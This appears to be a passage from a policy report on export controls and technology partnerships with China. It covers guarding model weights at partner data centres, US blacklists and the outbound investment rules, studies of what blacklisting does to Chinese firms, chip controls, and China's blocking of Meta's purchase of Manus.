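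Weights are harder to guard. A monitor can compute a model file's digital fingerprint to confirm that it matches the approved version, but this doesn't prove there is no second copy elsewhere. Slowing the copying is easier. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If the centre capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice. The cap would not stop a person from carrying out a disk, so the monitor would also need to control the storage hardware and the door.

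Access logs show which account opened which file, and the monitor can compare them with staff lists and door records. The logs are useful only if the partner's administrators cannot edit them, so a copy has to go to a system they don't control. Because the logs identify accounts rather than people, they also don't show when an engineer reads a file on a colleague's screen.

Timing matters more for AI models than it did for machine tools. McDonnell Douglas found its six machines after about five weeks, soon enough to get them back because CATIC still had to assemble them and connect the power. A military laboratory could be running a copied model the same day, and nobody could make it return every copy. Quarterly inspections might therefore be reasonable for chips, which stay in racks and have serial numbers, but would come far too late for model weights.

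The satellite cases also suggest that a monitor in the data centre would miss the most valuable help. When a large training run fails, the people who can explain why to the partner's engineers may be on a video call from California. An AI partnership could copy the 1998 rule and require separate approval before anyone helps a partner diagnose a failed run, with the monitor on the call. The monitor would need enough training to recognise when the advice goes beyond the licence, and the authority to end the call.

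## Blacklists and investment bans

A ban blocks the partnership entirely, while a licence condition lets the partner have the technology but limits what it may do with it, so somebody has to keep watching. Under a ban, the exporter only has to check the partner's name against a list. This takes far less work than finding out what a machine makes, but the check fails if the partner buys through a company with another name.

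Refusing a deal also leaves a supplier with no staff on site and little knowledge of what the buyer gets elsewhere. McDonnell Douglas, by contrast, found its six machines at Nanchang because it had the right to inspect them. A ban cannot recover technology already transferred, and most of AMD's design had probably reached its Chinese partners before the US government blacklisted them.

The effect of a ban depends on how other suppliers respond, as the invented image-recognition project from the section on measurement shows. If the company refused the project, it would prevent the whole average gain of 1.44 months. A firewall that halved the chance of diversion would prevent half of that and keep the civilian work going. If the governments of the other main suppliers joined the ban and backfill fell from 60 to 20 per cent, the joint ban would prevent 2.88 months, twice as much as the company's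 refusal alone.

### The American instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports to named organisations | In force |
| 50 per cent rule | Exports to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 1260H list | Pentagon purchases from named Chinese companies | In force; wider from 2027 |
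| 1286 list | Pentagon-funded research with named foreign institutions | In force |
| Outbound investment rule | American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI | In force since January 2025; stricter version proposed |

The Entity List only requires a licence, but for most Chinese entries it works almost as a ban because the Commerce Department presumes it will refuse. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts 3,313 entries from 88 countries, of which about 1,100 are Chinese. The department never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but it added 308 in 2024.

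An entry on the US Entity List covers only the organisation it names, so a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended the restrictions to any company that listed entities own by 50 per cent or more. The Chinese parent of the Dutch chip maker Nexperia had been on the list since December 2024, so the rule covered Nexperia too. Within days the Dutch government took power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing a risk that its technology would leave Europe, and China stopped exports from the Chinese plant that packaged most of Nexperia's chips. European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production.

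BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it by two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The rule could return in January 2027, so a company signing a contract that runs past then has reason to check ownership as if the rule already applied.

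Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover partners like Continental Aerospace and iFlytek Digital, whose ties to a Chinese group don't show up as a majority stake.

BIS has also started to restrict Chinese customers without naming them. Its November 2026 licensing rule covers any data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese company therefore can't escape the rule by setting up a new subsidiary, but the rule treats a Chinese games company the same as a missile designer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

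### The Pentagon's two lists

The grounds for a 1260H listing can be thin. When the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, it cited their affiliation with China's industry ministry, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). For the robot maker Unitree, it cited a government designation for highly innovative small companies. Neither is evidence that the company has sold anything to the PLA, so a 1260H listing should prompt a search of procurement records, not replace one.

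Alibaba sued, arguing that it is not a military company and has no part in military-civil fusion. A law that took effect this year barred the Pentagon from dealing with any firm that lobbies for a listed company, and Washington's big lobbying firms dropped their Chinese clients. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reported that on 26 October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing that ban in Alibaba's case. The judge did not rule on the listing itself. According to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026), the list is expected to expand in 2027 to cover goods and services that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers, which would affect many more companies.

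The 1286 list serves a similar purpose for research. It names more than 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, and since the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them. The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports that the Pentagon has now added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to the list. Shanghai Jiao Tong won its contract for an automated kill web in January 2024, more than two years before it was listed.

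### Restricting investment

Investors often give companies management advice, introductions to customers and help with hiring as well as money. This help was the main reason for the US outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025. The rule bans American investment in Chinese companies that build AI for military or intelligence use, or that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations. Americans who invest in companies building some less powerful systems only have to notify the Treasury.

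The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. That number is hard to interpret because the rule may have scared investors off, few deals may have fallen within its scope, or some investors may have failed to report. American venture investment in China had also already fallen sharply before 2025. A count of abandoned deals would be more informative, but investors don't file notifications for those.

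Congress put the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, and the Treasury proposed rules to carry it out in October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the rules would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, add biotechnology to the covered technologies, and ban those deals with 1260H companies that now require only a notification. They would also cover hypersonic weapons and supercomputing, and extend to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American fund could therefore presumably still buy Alibaba's publicly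 traded shares. The public can comment until 7 December. The January 2025 rule applies until the Treasury issues a final one.

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been lenient on technology controls. They follow the shift to country-wide restrictions that Kot saw in chip controls.

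### Europe and Japan

Europe and Japan ban fewer partners by name. The EU has no list of Chinese military companies, though its sanctions over Ukraine cover some Chinese companies that supply Russia's arms industry. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, national authorities can require a licence to export an item that isn't on the control list if it may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' foreign investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, but did not ban any.

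Japan's economy ministry publishes a Foreign End User List of organisations that it associates with weapons of mass destruction. Exporters need a licence to supply them unless the goods clearly won't be used for such weapons. Japan and the Netherlands tightened licensing of chipmaking tools in 2023. A company on the American Entity List can still be a lawful partner for a German or Japanese firm, provided the deal involves nothing that American law controls.

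### What a listing does to a company

Albertson and colleagues at the American research organisation MITRE made the broadest attempt to measure the effects of blacklisting. They followed the finances of 149 blacklisted Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024 and compared the change after blacklisting with the change at similar firms that were not blacklisted over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Blacklisting reduced revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and staff by 33 per cent, but had no clear effect on profit or solvency. The loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent after five, although the later figure depends on the few firms that Washington blacklisted before 2020.

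These large effects may overstate the damage. Only 12 per cent of the 1,227 Chinese firms in the sample frame had enough data, and each needed at least three years of accounts after listing, so the study mostly describes firms that survived and kept reporting. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether a firm had moved business into new companies. If it had, part of the lost revenue went to an unlisted affiliate, and the PLA may have lost nothing.

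Revenue is also an odd way to measure the effect of a control on supplies. One proposed explanation for lower revenue after a listing is that customers avoid the firm because it looks risky. Those customers would mostly be commercial, since an American listing is unlikely to put off the PLA, so a firm could lose half its sales and still do as much military work as before.

Patents are a closer measure of what the lists are meant to slow. *Technological Decoupling*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched firms that joined the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Listed firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than they otherwise would have, or 14.0 per cent fewer after adjusting for quality using citations. The entire decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before they were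 listed. This suggests that the list worked largely by ending collaboration, which is how tacit knowledge moves. Firms in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock were less affected, and these are the firms a military would most want to hire.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) found the opposite in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*. Among companies traded on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, they found that being placed on the Entity List significantly raised both patent applications and research spending. Albertson and colleagues cite four more papers with similar results.

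Part of the disagreement may come from the samples. Companies on the stock exchange tend to be larger and can raise money more easily, and strong firms also coped better in the World Bank study. The measures also matter, because a company that has to redesign a product around a missing American part will spend more on research and may file more patents, even if the new product is worse. The drop in citation-adjusted patents is therefore better evidence about capability than a rise in spending, though neither measures how long any weapon was delayed.

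### Joint papers after a university is listed

An Entity List entry may discourage joint papers, even though it does not forbid them because of the exemption for fundamental research. Simply counting joint papers before and after a listing would be misleading, because Chinese science was changing at the same time. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2022 the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it could analyse, mainly because the number of purely Chinese papers grew faster than the number of joint ones.

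The decline was smallest in engineering, at 2.7 percentage points, and largest in psychology, at 17.3. Many of the listed universities, including the Seven Sons, are engineering schools, so if listing had caused the decline, engineering should have seen a large one. Engineering may have had fewer joint papers to lose. A proper test would compare listed universities with similar unlisted ones over the same years.

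In the World Bank study, inventors at blacklisted companies had fewer American co-inventors on their patents after the listing, and more from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Contact with these places, most of them American allies or partners, therefore replaced some of the lost contact with Americans.

Wider tension between the US and China also seems to affect scientific exchange, independently of blacklists. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that from 2016, before most of the listings, Chinese scientists became less likely to cite American papers than British ones, while American scientists went on citing Chinese work as before. The effect of the Pentagon's new funding ban is easier to test. If the House China committee repeated its count of Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors in 2028, the result would show whether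 the ban had any effect.

### Chips and military buyers

Export controls on advanced chips apply to the whole of China, so they don't depend on listing particular companies. The best available figures suggest that the controls have kept China short of computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent.

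Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls. Kessler, who runs the controls, was defending them. American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without controls, and Chinese operators have good reason to keep their machines out of public databases. Smuggling and the TSMC dies that reached Huawei weakened the controls by an unknown amount.

These restrictions probably affect the PLA less than they affect China's big AI laboratories, because most military buyers need far fewer chips. In 2022, CSET's *Silicon Twist* found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify in the PLA's public purchase records for 2020. WireScreen's records show that the PLA was still seeking restricted Nvidia chips in 2025, which suggests that military buyers still preferred them to Chinese ones. But the two studies counted different things. Repeating the 2020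 count on recent records would show how far the PLA has had to switch to Chinese chips.

### Replacement suppliers

Critics of blacklists argue that the PLA will buy from unlisted companies instead. The procurement data support this for ordinary software. Most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers were not under sanctions, and their contracts were small enough for many firms to fill, so blacklisting a few of these suppliers would accomplish little.

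Defenders reply that some firms are much harder to replace. China has no other chipmaker like SMIC, and another company could not take over its most advanced production lines in a year. A list is most useful when it concentrates on such firms. Adding 308 names in a year makes sense only if many of them are fronts for these firms, and in that case an ownership rule would cover them with less paperwork.

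Allied companies can also replace American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers did stop selling to restricted Chinese customers, but the customers made up for the loss by forming new links with Chinese and other non-American suppliers. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in China in fields that Washington had restricted with those in other fields. American applications fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the restricted fields, while applications from other foreign countries did not fall significantly. Companies usually patent where they plan to sell or license, so this is a rough sign that the others stayed in the market.

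The usual approach is to persuade allies to join the restrictions, as the Netherlands and Japan did on chipmaking tools and as the House China committee wants allies to do in aerospace. Where allies refuse, a licence with conditions may protect more than a ban, because the American supplier at least keeps its right to inspect.

### Domestic substitutes

A more serious objection is that bans lead China to learn to do without American technology. Albertson and colleagues cite evidence that affected Chinese firms raised their research spending by roughly half and patented more after a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese firms that develop the technology the restricted fields build on. Han, Jiang and Mei found the same pattern, with listed firms and their customers losing profits and inventing less while their suppliers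 became more productive and more original.

China's reliance on American science has also changed. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) measured how much Chinese invention draws on American science by linking 6.4 million Chinese patents to 38 million scientific papers through shared phrases. Earlier researchers mostly used the 1 per cent of Chinese patents that companies also file in the United States. If Chinese invention now relies more on Chinese science, withholding American knowledge harms it less than it would have in 2010.

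One reply is that China wanted substitutes for American chips anyway. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, then allowed them again that summer. Chinese regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying it. The push for substitutes continued after the ban ended, so the ban cannot have been its only cause.

Defenders of bans can also point out that downstream companies, which use the restricted technology, patented less. Arms makers are mostly downstream. They lose immediately, while any gain from a better Chinese supplier comes later, which for jet engines meant decades later. On this evidence, a ban delays China's progress. It is most useful for a technology that China could not master within the life of the weapons in question, and least useful for one that a Chinese supplier has nearly finished developing.

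### Lost sales and research budgets

American chip companies warn that lost Chinese sales will shrink the research that keeps them ahead. There is good evidence for the lost sales. Crosignani and colleagues found that the affected suppliers struggled to find other customers and lost $130 billion in market value. Some also stopped selling to unrestricted Chinese customers, so they lost more business than the lists required.

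The link to research is weaker. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model in which lower revenue leads chipmakers to spend less on research, but it models American firms losing access to China's commercial market, which goes much further than the lists. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, raised its research spending from $8.7 billion to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025, because demand for AI chips elsewhere grew so fast. The objection probably holds for toolmakers that depend on Chinese customers and have no such growth elsewhere. A government could answer it by funding some of their research, which would be cheaper than dropping a control that works.

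### Manus and China's own bans

In April 2025 China also barred 11 American organisations from trading with China or making new investments there, and banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities. Both sets of measures are now suspended on nearly the same timetable as the American 50 per cent rule. On 9 November 2026 China's commerce ministry extended each suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) and *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Companies can apply for permission to deal with the named organisations.

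China's most important decision for AI companies came in April 2026, when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up whose software agents carry out tasks such as research and coding. Manus's founders built it in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark invested in it, and the US Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark whether the outbound investment rule applied. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025.

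Washington took an interest in Manus because the company was receiving American money, and Beijing did because Chinese technology was leaving the country. Manus had built its product largely on other developers' models, so it was doubtful that the 2025 rule covered the investment. The Treasury's proposed ban on funding companies that develop any AI system would much more clearly cover it. A company with Chinese founders and engineers remains within Beijing's reach even if it is based in Singapore. A foreign buyer should therefore make Chinese approval a condition of the sale and wait for it before moving staff or merging code.
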